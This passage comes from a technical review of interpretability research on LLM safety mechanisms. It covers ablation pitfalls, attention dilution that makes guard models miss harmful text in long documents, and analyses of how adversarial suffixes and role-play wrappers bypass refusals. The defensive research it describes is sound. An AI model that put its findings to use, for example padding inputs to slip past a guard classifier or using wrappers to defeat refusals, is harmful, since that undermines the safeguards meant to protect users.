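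Some self-repair needs no backup component. Before producing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and enlarges whatever is left. If $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

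$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If the logit is 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how thoroughly backup heads can hide another head's role. The paper uses sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three heads help copy the right name to the output. The logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and ablating all three heads changes that margin by just 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate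 effects.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the main heads but held the backups they had found at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply. The method needs a set of main heads to start from, which the engineer doesn't yet have.

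Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backups were already active. They studied four chat models that judged statements true or false at a single token, much as a guard model produces its label. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons on a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

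$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components and found that 52, which they call counterweights, had a reliably negative slope $\gamma_r$. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is neutral. An ablation therefore makes the component appear to start compensating, although it followed the same rule throughout. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. This figure may be lower than Rushing and Nanda's because replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

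In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from a small model one by one. As they did so, the net contribution of backup heads grew, and the suppression that other heads normally exert fell almost to zero. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backups did not produce the same backup response.

Under either account, a small effect after an ablation doesn't show that a head is unimportant. Counterweights could also weaken a boost if they push harder when the signal is stronger than normal. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test signals above the normal level.

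### Ablations that break the model

A large effect can also mislead, because an ablation can put the model in a state that never occurs on real text. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false version, so the neutral midpoint is 4. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting the neuron to 3 corresponds to $\lambda = -1$, and setting it to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -4$. Zero ablation therefore sends an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of only removing the evidence for "true". Mean ablation is close to the neutral point on average but can be far from it on a particular statement.

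The choice between zero and mean ablation can change which heads seem important. Park, Jeong and Kang compared heads that became active after a model learned to reason with heads that were active only in the original model. In a pilot with mean ablation, removing five heads of either kind lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. Zero ablation of five to ten heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0 for the reasoning heads and to 53.0 for the original model's heads. The original model's heads therefore seem more important than the reasoning heads under zero ablation but equally important under mean ablation, although the two tests may not have used exactly the same heads.

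Park, Jeong and Kang chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation did not separate the groups well. This is a weak reason, since general damage to the model can also create differences between groups. Zeroing a third group of heads, which the model used for trivia questions, reduced the smaller model's score to zero on all four benchmarks. One benchmark was multiple choice, where even guessing should earn some points, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. In a larger model, zeroing such a group raised the score on two of the benchmarks and lowered it slightly on the others. Park, Jeong and Kang treat a large drop only as evidence that a group is necessary under complete removal.

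In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a milder knockout that lets each token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no meaningful information. In the six models they tested, the last token already gave these two positions 64% to 80% of its attention. Their prompts ask for, say, an animal that is not an amphibian, and models often answer "frog". Applying the knockout to every layer from the middle of the model onwards raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on such prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, so attention in those layers had been promoting the wrong answer. This gain is more convincing than a drop would be, because general damage rarely improves accuracy. Its exact size is probably overstated, because they picked the best starting layer using the same prompts.

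### Controls

To show that particular heads matter, researchers should compare them with the same number of random heads from the same layers, but this is not always possible. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no separate set of heads could match it. Ablating the group had an effect of 108.5%, more than the whole ability under study, compared with 20.3% and 23.9% for the substitute controls. The ablation also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which makes the correct next token about 120 times less likely on average.

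Removing random heads may also do much less damage than removing the heads of interest. Gong and colleagues dealt with this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups, so the backups responded to the loss of particular heads rather than to the amount of damage.

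Researchers also need to check that the model still writes coherent text, or that a guard model still outputs one of its labels. In jailbreak experiments, a script that searches for refusal phrases would count gibberish as compliance. Repeating an experiment with zero, mean and resample ablation helps separate a head's role from damage caused by a particular ablation method. To account for redundancy and self-repair, researchers need to ablate heads in groups and, where they know which heads act as backups, hold those heads' outputs fixed.

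Benign prompts show whether an intervention has simply changed the model's general tendencies. A guard model that labels everything "unsafe" after a boost will catch every threat, so the engineer should apply the same boost to a 60-token passage about lunch and check that the label stays "safe". Other abilities need testing too. In their work on reasoning heads, Park and colleagues scaled up one group of heads by 30% and raised a model's score on one mathematics benchmark from 56 to 60, but its scores on two others fell.

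If an intervention has no effect, researchers should confirm that it actually ran. Fast attention code often doesn't store the full table of weights, so an edit to that table may do nothing. Recording the weights before and after the intervention reveals this problem, as well as boosts that are too weak, such as Dangal and Shakya's. Patching a run with its own activations should leave the output unchanged. Patching in the whole residual stream from another run should reproduce that run's output, and Gupta and colleagues recovered about 100% of it at every layer. That result shows that the patching code works, but it can't show which head matters.

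## Do guard models miss harmful text because they attend to it less?

Adding harmless text to a document can lower the attention weight on a threat even if the threat's own score stays the same. Suppose one harmful token scores 5 above each of $n$ harmless tokens. Its attention weight is

$$a = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

which is 0.60 when $n$ is 100 and 0.015 when $n$ is 10,000. Doubling all the head's scores turns the lead of 5 into a lead of 10 and restores the weight to 0.69.

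| Harmless tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Weight with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.18 |

This loss of share is called dilution. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that it must happen in every ordinary attention head once a text is long enough. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores never exceeds $\delta$, no token in a text of $n$ tokens can have a weight above $e^\delta/n$. They measured this gap in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code and found averages of 5.7 and 5.8. In a few heads the gap was far larger, up to 33, and such a head could keep nearly all its attention on one token in any document a guard model is likely to see.

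*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a token's lead in attention score has to grow with the logarithm of the input length to keep its weight steady. For example, keeping the weight at 0.60 takes a lead of 5.0 in an input of 100 tokens and 9.6 in one of 10,000. Dilution is therefore certain once the input is long enough, but we can't tell from this arithmetic how strong it is at 20,000 tokens, or whether it makes guard models miss threats.

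### How recall falls as documents grow

Chen and colleagues took labelled prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one at one of five positions in the Wikipedia text. As the inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average unsafe recall fell from 76% to 25% across the 15 guard models, which include strict and loose settings of the same two Qwen3Guard models. Recall on safe items rose by 1.3 points on average, so the models mostly shifted towards the label "safe" on long inputs. The drop in unsafe recall varied a lot, with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard losing 15 points and WildGuard 86. Six of the models also lost between 33 and 41 points when the filler was chat logs, computer code or Chinese text.

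Guard models could miss harmful text in longer inputs because it makes up a smaller share of the input or because the input is longer. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues filled whole inputs with copies of the same harmful text. Recall on these inputs fell from 85% to 68% as length increased, a loss of 18 points, compared with 51 points when the harmful text was diluted. They concluded that dilution was the main cause of the failure.

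That conclusion is reasonable, but subtracting 18 from 51 doesn't give the exact effect of dilution. Replacing the harmless text with copies also adds evidence of harm. Even at 256 words, recall was 9 points higher with copies than with filler. In a very long input, hundreds of copies may offset some of the effect of length, so length alone could reduce recall for a single threat by more than 18 points.

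Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found dilution in general chat models too. They gave three models numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. More caution about flagging would normally have reduced these false flags, so the models were getting worse at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones. The experiment shows dilution in the models' behaviour but doesn't establish the mechanism, because they did not measure attention and their lists grew longer as the harmful share fell.

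### Attention, scores and verdicts

In the six guard models where they measured attention to the harmful span, Chen and colleagues also measured the margin, which is the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The model answers "safe" when the margin is negative. As the inputs grew, attention, margin and recall all fell together. When the inputs were filled with copies of the harmful text, however, attention to the harm was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and margins did not shift consistently towards "safe".

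Attention to the harmful text fell by a factor of only 3 to 5 as the inputs grew 128 times longer. In the example above, a token with a lead of 5 loses 98% of its weight when the harmless text grows a hundredfold, while a token with a lead of 10 loses only 31%. The guard models probably contain some heads that give harmful text a large lead, which would keep the average attention from falling further.

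Chen and colleagues then correlated the three quantities across 48 points, one for each model at each length. Since all three quantities change with length, they also calculated partial correlations that control for length.

| Pair | Correlation | After removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

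They describe these results as consistent with a chain from attention to margin to verdict, but "not strict causality", because something they did not measure could affect all three. Differences between the guard models are an obvious candidate, since they probably account for much of the variation that remains after controlling for length. A better-trained model may both attend more to harm and catch more of it. But a model that attends more to harm does not always catch more of it. At 32,768 words, the heads most focused on harm gave it 9.4% of their attention in Llama Guard 3 and 3.9% in NemotronGuard V2, yet Llama Guard 3 caught 14.5% of the harmful items and NemotronGuard V2 caught 25.1%.

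Comparing many inputs within the same model avoids this problem. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, did this for a different task, where small language models had to retrieve a code number from a long text. Over 126,473 trials on five models, attention to the sentence with the number explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the model lost on the right answer, while length explained 2% to 8%. In one model, performance barely changed until attention fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. Liu did not change the attention weights in any trial, and calls the evidence predictive, not causal.

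The retrieval results also complicate the simple arithmetic, because neutral filler barely lowered accuracy. One model still answered at least 96% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of it. Accuracy collapsed when the filler contained sentences that gave a different number for the same item. A guard model, however, does badly even when the text around the threat is ordinary Wikipedia text. The difference may be that a retrieval question names a specific item for the attention heads to match, while a guard model has to look for any kind of harm.

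### Hiding the filler and boosting the threat

To test causes, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on harmful inputs of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words. In one, they masked everything except the harmful span and the model's template, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left the same amount of random filler visible instead of the harmful span, the models labelled only 24.0% of the inputs "unsafe", so shortening the visible text wasn't enough to produce the gain.

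So the guard models could recognise much of the harm they missed in the full documents. But masking the filler both raises the attention weight on the threat and removes whatever the filler's value vectors contributed, so the gain of 22 points combines the two effects. In the toy guard model from the start, masking "lunch" would give "kill" more weight and would also remove a push towards "safe".

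The exact figures are also uncertain. The starting recall of 47.8% is higher than expected from the main test, in which the same six models averaged about 53% at 4,000 words, 40% at 16,000 and 29% at 32,000. The two experiments may have used different samples or ways of reading the verdict. Masking can also lower accuracy by itself. In Liu's retrieval task, hiding neutral filler while leaving the remaining words at their original positions lowered one model's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler had not lowered it when visible. If the masks in the guard-model test also kept the original positions, 70.2% may underestimate how well the models can do with the threat alone.

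In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the attention weights directly. They ranked the heads by how much more attention per token each gave to the harmful span than to the filler, and by how consistently it did so across lengths. In the top 5% of heads, they multiplied the decision token's attention to the harmful span by 2, 4 or 8.

| Boost | Change in recall, selected heads |
|---|---|
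| 2× | +1.5 points |
| 4× | +3.8 points |
| 8× | +6.4 points |

Applying the same boosts to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This experiment changed only some attention weights and kept the documents and models the same, so it is the best evidence that low attention causes some of the misses.

The random heads are a weaker control than they seem, because they matched the selected heads in number but not in how much they already attended to the harm. If a random head gives the threat 0.05% of its attention, an eightfold boost raises this to only 0.4%. The comparison therefore can't show whether the selected heads have a special role in judging harm or just had more attention to multiply. The experiment also used only harmful inputs, so without the same boost on a harmless passage, we can't tell how much of the gain came from a general push towards "unsafe".

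The 6.4 points do not measure everything attention contributed to the failure. The boost changed only what the decision token read directly. If an early head had failed to copy the threat to a full stop, the decision token still could not read it there. The other 95% of heads, which accounted for between about half and 72% of the attention to the harm, also kept their original weights. Later layers may also have counteracted the stronger signal, as the counterweights in some chat models do.

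The gain could also exceed 6.4 points with a larger boost, since each doubling added another 1.5 to 2.6 points, with no sign of levelling off. If guard models have a threshold like the one in Liu's retrieval task, a boost just below it would do little, and a slightly larger one could do much more.

Still, the boost was substantial. At the longest length, the heads most focused on harm gave it between 3% and 15% of their attention on average, and an eightfold boost would raise weights of that size to roughly 21% to 58%. Yet recall rose only from 47.8% to about 54%, so the boost recovered about one in eight of the missed items, after subtracting any it caused the models to miss. If the engineer's guard model behaves like these six, more attention could plausibly have produced "unsafe" for some missed threats, but this particular boost would probably not have done so for any given one.

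### What dilution leaves unexplained

Recall fell by 18 points on inputs made entirely of harmful text, even though attention to the harmful text rose in the six models where Chen and colleagues measured it. They suggest that some inputs approached or exceeded a model's length limit, or that the models had trouble with positions beyond those in their training.

Longer inputs can apparently hurt a model's performance even when it finds the relevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added about 30,000 tokens of essays to exam questions. Llama 3.1 could still recite the original material exactly for 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues masked all the added text. Liu objects that masking leaves unnatural gaps between positions, so that loss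 can't be attributed to length. But Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of visible blank space cut one model's score on exam questions from 59% to 36%. Judging whether a passage is a threat may be closer to answering an exam question than to looking up a number, so length could matter more for guard models than it did for retrieval.

Some of the failures are unreadable answers rather than missed threats. At 32,768 words, WildGuard gave an unreadable answer to 40% of inputs and NemotronGuard V3 to 36%. Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable answer as wrong, so an unreadable answer to a harmful input lowered recall just as a verdict of "safe" would. More attention to the threat might not help a model that has stopped answering in the required format. Unreadable answers were rare in most of the other models, so they can't explain the overall decline.

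The position of the harmful text also mattered. In prompts of about 16,000 words, recall was 31 points higher when the harm was at the beginning or end than when it was in between. For responses of that length, the difference was 18 points. The harmful text was the same share of the input in every position, so its share alone can't explain the gap. Attention heads might attend less to the middle, but the study did not report attention by position. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a different pattern, with detection mostly best at the beginning and worst at the end.

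Chen and colleagues found that filler on the same topic as the threat gave slightly higher recall than random filler at every length, by 1.7 to 4.5 points on average. If harmless text only competed for attention, same-topic filler should lower recall the most, because it resembles the threat most closely. They think it keeps the model sensitive to risk. The effect may depend on the setting. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found that relevant documents tended to change verdicts somewhat more often than random ones, though not for every model.

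She and her colleagues also found a pattern that dilution does not predict well. They tested five guard models on harmful questions with harmless Wikipedia passages attached, as a search-based chatbot would attach them. With five passages, 10.9% of the verdicts on questions changed, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong. Most of the changes occurred with just one passage. This large first effect fits dilution, because one passage can easily reduce a short question to a tenth of the input. But ten passages reduce the question's share much further, and they changed few additional verdicts in most models. The guard models may have reacted partly to the unfamiliar format.

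Ghorbanpour and Fraser found something similar when they kept the length fixed and raised the proportion of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. The models caught a larger fraction of the harmful sentences, even though each one took up no more of the list than before and the other harmful sentences should have competed with it for attention. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have a built-in expectation of how common harmful text is. A guard model might similarly treat a document full of meeting notes as probably safe and need stronger evidence to answer "unsafe".

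The guard models labelled 24% of inputs "unsafe" when the harmful span was hidden and only random filler was visible, even though Chen and colleagues had removed any Wikipedia text that a set of guard models flagged. The six models falsely flagged 17% of safe items in the main test, but that test had a different mix of lengths and included safe items from benchmarks, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The masking may also have produced inputs unlike anything the models had seen. The models flagged 47.8% of harmful inputs when they saw the whole document, but some of those flags were probably not real detections. If 24% is the right baseline, the models exceeded it by 24 points with the whole document and by 46 points with the threat alone.

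### Chunking and sharpening

The simplest fix is to split the document into chunks, run the guard model on each, and flag the document if the model flags any chunk. In a 128-word chunk, the engineer's 60-token threat would be roughly a third of the text instead of 0.3%. With 256-word chunks, the six models' average F1 score on the longest inputs rose from 40 to 78.

The gain from chunking doesn't show that low attention was the problem, because chunking also shortens the input, moves the threat and removes the surrounding topic. It would help under almost any explanation of the failure. Chunking can also split a threat in two, or separate it from the sentence that shows it was a joke.

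Every extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If a guard model wrongly flags each harmless chunk with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a document of $N$ chunks with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Even with $p$ at only 0.3%, the chance of at least one false alarm across 512 chunks is 79%. The measured rate was close to this, at 75% of safe inputs when 32,768 words were split into 64-word chunks. With 512-word chunks, it was 35%. The rate could be higher for ordinary company files, because the Wikipedia filler used in the test had already passed a filter made of guard models.

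The other repair, sharpening, keeps the document whole and scales up the attention scores in selected heads. Unlike the boost, it doesn't require knowing where the threat is. Researchers have also tried it as a defence against jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues applied it to the heads that consistently favoured harmful text. Doubling the attention scores in 10% of heads raised average F1 on the longest inputs from 40 to 56. Multiplying them by ten raised it only to 49, and lowered F1 on the shortest inputs from 83 to 79.

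Veličković and colleagues explain that extreme sharpening can backfire because a head sometimes gives the wrong token the highest score, and sharpening then moves attention further from the right one. If a harmless word scores 1 point higher than the threat, the threat gets 37% as much attention as that word. Doubling the scores cuts this to 14%, and multiplying the original scores by ten cuts it to almost zero.

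For their final system, Chen and colleagues chose separate settings for each input length and for prompts and responses. The system keeps any "unsafe" verdict from the original model and applies the repair only to the other inputs. The table shows averages for six guard models on the held-out part of the main test and on two existing benchmarks of model responses, which the researchers lengthened with Wikipedia text.

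| Test | F1: original | F1: chunking | F1: sharpening | False alarms: original | False alarms: chunking | False alarms: sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3G-long | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 26.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| RShield-long | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 24.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

On the main test, both repairs caught more harm but also raised more false alarms. The lower false-alarm rates in the other two rows are odd, because a system that keeps every original "unsafe" verdict can't correct a genuine false alarm. The drop probably comes from unreadable answers, which count as errors on safe inputs too, so an error disappears if the second run produces a readable "safe". Some of the improvement may therefore come from restoring the answer format rather than helping the model detect threats.

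The averages also hide large differences between models. Over all five of the study's test sets, sharpening improved the two NemotronGuard models by about 27 points, but PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard by less than 2. Chunking slightly lowered PolyGuard's average. Sharpening comes closer than chunking to testing the attention explanation, because it directly changes only attention patterns. But Chen and colleagues did not report results for applying the same sharpening to random heads, and a sharpened head can also move attention to text other than the threat.

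Dilution is easier to see in a much simpler detector, as are the false alarms that fixing it can cause. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on Gemini's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One kind scores every token and averages the scores using weights from its own softmax. After training on short prompts, it missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts and gave no false alarms on long harmless ones. Replacing the softmax average with the highest token score in each of the probe's heads eliminated the misses, but the probe then flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

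Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. Also trained only on short prompts, this version missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. The windows kept the rest of the prompt from diluting a few harmful tokens, and the averaging made a single odd token less likely to set off an alarm. Training the original softmax probe on long prompts worked about as well, with 1.3% misses and 1.2% false alarms, but took 22 times the resources. The softmax probe could therefore detect long attacks, but it had to learn scores that held up against far more harmless text than it had seen in short prompts.

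## Does attention drawn away from a harmful request explain compliance?

According to the dilution account, a guard model misses a threat because a long document draws attention away from it. Hu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks work similarly in chat models. In their account, the text an attacker puts around a harmful request draws attention away from it, so the model no longer refuses. They call this attention slipping and present it as a universal feature of jailbreaks. Their account fits the change in attention they measured during successful attacks, but it explains less well why some attacks fail or why blocking the attacker's text can restore refusals.

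### How attention changes during an attack

Hu and colleagues ran an automated attack on 100 harmful requests. The attack appends a 60-token suffix to each request and rewrites the suffix over 2,000 steps to make the model comply. They tracked each head's attention to the request with the suffix, divided by its attention to the request without it. For example, a head whose share of attention on the request falls from 0.40 to 0.12 when the suffix is added has a ratio of 0.3. The ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 in Gemma2-9B-It, and it also fell in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

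Dilution can't explain this fall, because the suffix was the same length at the start and the end. The suffix also can't have changed how the model represented the request, because tokens attend only backwards, so the keys and values at the request's positions don't depend on the text after it. The suffix can only change how later tokens use those keys and values, either by competing for attention or by altering the last token's query.

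A median of ratios also hides which heads changed. A head whose attention to the request falls from 0.001 to 0.0003 has the same ratio as one whose attention falls from 0.5 to 0.15, although the larger loss probably matters far more.

To study other kinds of attack, Hu and colleagues took finished jailbreaks and replaced all, half, a quarter, an eighth or none of the attacker's text with the placeholder "x". The less they replaced, the more often the models complied and the lower the ratio fell. This held for suffixes, requests rewritten inside a larger prompt, and requests that follow a series of example conversations.

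The placeholders are a weak comparison, though. A row of x's gives the heads little to attend to, so almost any meaningful text might draw more attention away from the request. A better comparison would use harmless text of the same length, with which the model still refuses. If that text lowered the ratio just as much, low attention to the request would not be enough to cause compliance.

### A defence that should work either way

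Hu and colleagues' defence is the sharpening that Chen and colleagues later applied to guard models. It divides the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1. It also keeps $A$, the total attention on the prompt, the same. In terms of the original weights $a_i$, the new weights are

$$a_i' = A\,\frac{a_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j a_j^{1/T}}$$

As in guard models, sharpening can backfire when the wrong token scores highest. If attention has already shifted from the request to a suffix, sharpening could shift it further. For example, if a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a suffix token, 0.3 to a word in the request and 0.2 to a third token, sharpening at $T = 0.2$ lowers the request word's weight to 0.07.

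Hu and colleagues expect the defence to work whether the model's attention concentrates on the request or on the attacker's text. In the first case, the model should detect the harm and refuse. In the second, it may process the request too poorly to give the harmful answer. The defence's success therefore can't confirm that jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the request.

They tested it on jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence was 100%. They also tested two existing defences. Token Highlighter weakens the input vectors of tokens that seem to drive compliance, and SmoothLLM makes random changes to 20 copies of the prompt and combines the answers. The table shows averages over the four models. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions for which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a model's answer over an older model's.

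| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Sharpening attention halved the jailbreak success rate with a small loss in quality, but the results ranged from 28% in Gemma to 75% in Mistral. SmoothLLM lowered the success rate the most, although it changes the prompt at random and does not target attention. Many jailbreaks seem fragile, so a defence may stop them without fixing the fault that made the model comply.

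Hu and colleagues also found that the attention ratio rose as they strengthened the two older defences, and concluded that these defences work partly by reducing attention slipping. But damaging an optimised suffix could both stop the attack and make the suffix attract less attention, without the change in attention affecting the answer.

The success rate is also a limited test of the mechanism because it counts only harmful answers, so it doesn't distinguish a refusal from a confused answer about something else. Counting refusals separately, and measuring the attention ratio while the defence is running, would show which of the two expected effects occurs. Hu and colleagues report only success rates and answer quality for sharpening.

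The defence still has practical value. Even when the attack could adapt to it, sharpening at $T = 0.2$ lowered the average success rate from 42% to 23%. Most of the reduction came from the weaker models. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 63% to 11%, while Llama 3.1's fell only from 11% to 9%.

### Comparing attacks that worked with attacks that failed

If low attention to a request causes compliance, attention should be lower when an attack works than when a similar one fails. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tests a version of this prediction with 200 harmful requests, placed in several jailbreak wrappers (fixed texts that surround a request) and in two harmless wrappers. The test included only the requests that each model refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen2.5, 130 for Llama 3.1 and 32 for Mistral. Another language model labelled each answer.

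Attention shifted from the request's tokens to the wrapper by about the same amount whether or not the model complied, although the researchers had expected a larger shift when it did. The two outcomes also did not differ consistently in the spread of attention, the attention on the first token and on nearby tokens, or changes in the size of the query, key and value vectors.

This result and Hu and colleagues' result can both be true. Suppose that wrapping 100 requests lowers the attention ratio to 0.3 every time, and that the model answers 70 of them. Without the wrapper, the ratio is 1 and the model refuses all 100. Across all 200 prompts, the correlation between the ratio and compliance is −0.73. But the ratio is 0.3 for every wrapped prompt, so it can't explain why 30 of the attacks failed. In this example, low attention might be necessary for compliance, but it isn't sufficient.

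The two studies also measured attention between different tokens. Hu and colleagues measured how much the last input token attends to the request. The wrapper study mainly measured how much the request's tokens attend to the wrapper. Since tokens can't attend to later ones, that measure leaves out any part of the wrapper that follows the request. It also leaves out the last token's attention to the request just before the model answers. The wrapper study is therefore good evidence against the hypothesis it tested, but only indirect evidence against attention slipping as Hu and colleagues define it.

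A smaller comparison in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) did find that harmful words in the prompt received less attention in 42 successful jailbreak attempts than in 58 failed ones. However, the wording of the attempts may explain both the attention and the outcome.

To remove differences between prompts, the wrapper study also sampled 100 answers from each of three models to a single wrapped request. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations predicted compliance well in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but less well in Mistral, where one outcome was much more common than the other. The researchers concluded that a simple shift of attention to the wrapper was not the best explanation for compliance. However, the activations came from the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of each answer, and by the later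 positions many answers had probably begun to refuse or comply openly.

The 100 samples can't rule out attention slipping. Every run had the same input, so the attention from the last input token to the request was identical in all of them. The answers differed only because the model samples its words partly at random. Low attention to the request could have raised the chance of compliance in every run, and comparing the runs that complied with those that refused would not reveal it.

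### A difference at the start of the answer

Complying and refusing runs do differ in what reaches the template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat model reads just before it starts its answer. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and put both in the same role-play wrapper. They measured how strongly the model's activations still separated harmful from harmless requests. A score of 1 means that, along the same direction, the separation is as strong as it is without the wrapper.

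In the later layers of three models, the score at the template tokens was between 0.09 and 0.14 when the wrapper prevented a refusal, and between 0.26 and 0.30 when the model still refused. At the request itself, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 even when refusal failed. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also reports harm signals that persist during attacks.

This comparison holds the wrapper fixed, so the presence of a wrapper doesn't explain the difference. But the wrappers cut average refusal rates to between 0% and 10.4%, which left few refusals to compare. The scores also describe activations, not attention weights. Less information about harm might reach the template tokens because heads attend less to the request, because they copy something different from it, or because the role-play text adds a signal that hides that information.

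### Nudging attention and removing heads

The wrapper study then intervened on selected heads. Adding a bias to the heads' attention scores or multiplying their outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance, even for heads whose complete removal affected it. Setting the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero reduced compliance much more on held-out jailbreaks, where the models had complied 74% of the time. Answers to harmless prompts stayed close to normal, so the ablation had not made the models refuse everything.

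The bias on attention scores comes closest to testing attention itself, and its weak effect counts against the simple explanation that the model complies because its attention is drawn away from the request. This result isn't decisive, because a small bias in a few heads might not have changed attention enough. The successful ablation doesn't isolate the effect of attention patterns, but it shows that some heads promote compliance under a jailbreak, and looking only at attention to the request would not reveal them.

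Chowdhury and colleagues found such heads in Llama 3.1 by patching. They ran the same prompt with and without a role-play scenario, then copied the outputs of three heads in one layer, at the template tokens only, from the run without the scenario into the run with it. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points on held-out requests. Patching random groups of heads did not reproduce the fall. Copying the outputs in the other direction raised compliance by only 20 points, so these heads carry only part of the scenario's effect.

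The wrapper's closing instructions affected compliance partly through an MLP. Replacing the output of one MLP in an earlier layer lowered compliance by 33 points, while replacing three heads lowered it by 30. Attention patterns would not show the MLP's contribution.

Interventions that restore refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the activations at the template tokens towards their average when the scenario is absent, the refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

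### Training attention to stay constant

If wrappers cause compliance by changing attention, a model that attends the same way with and without a wrapper should keep refusing. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* introduced a training method based on this idea. For tokens that appear in both the plain and the wrapped prompt, the method penalises differences in each head's attention weights between the two prompts. The researchers also tried a version that keeps MLP activations constant instead.

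The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model answered, averaged over three test sets of 100 prompts.

| Model | Before training | Constant attention | Constant MLP activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 42% | 18% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 22% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4% | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 24% | 29% |

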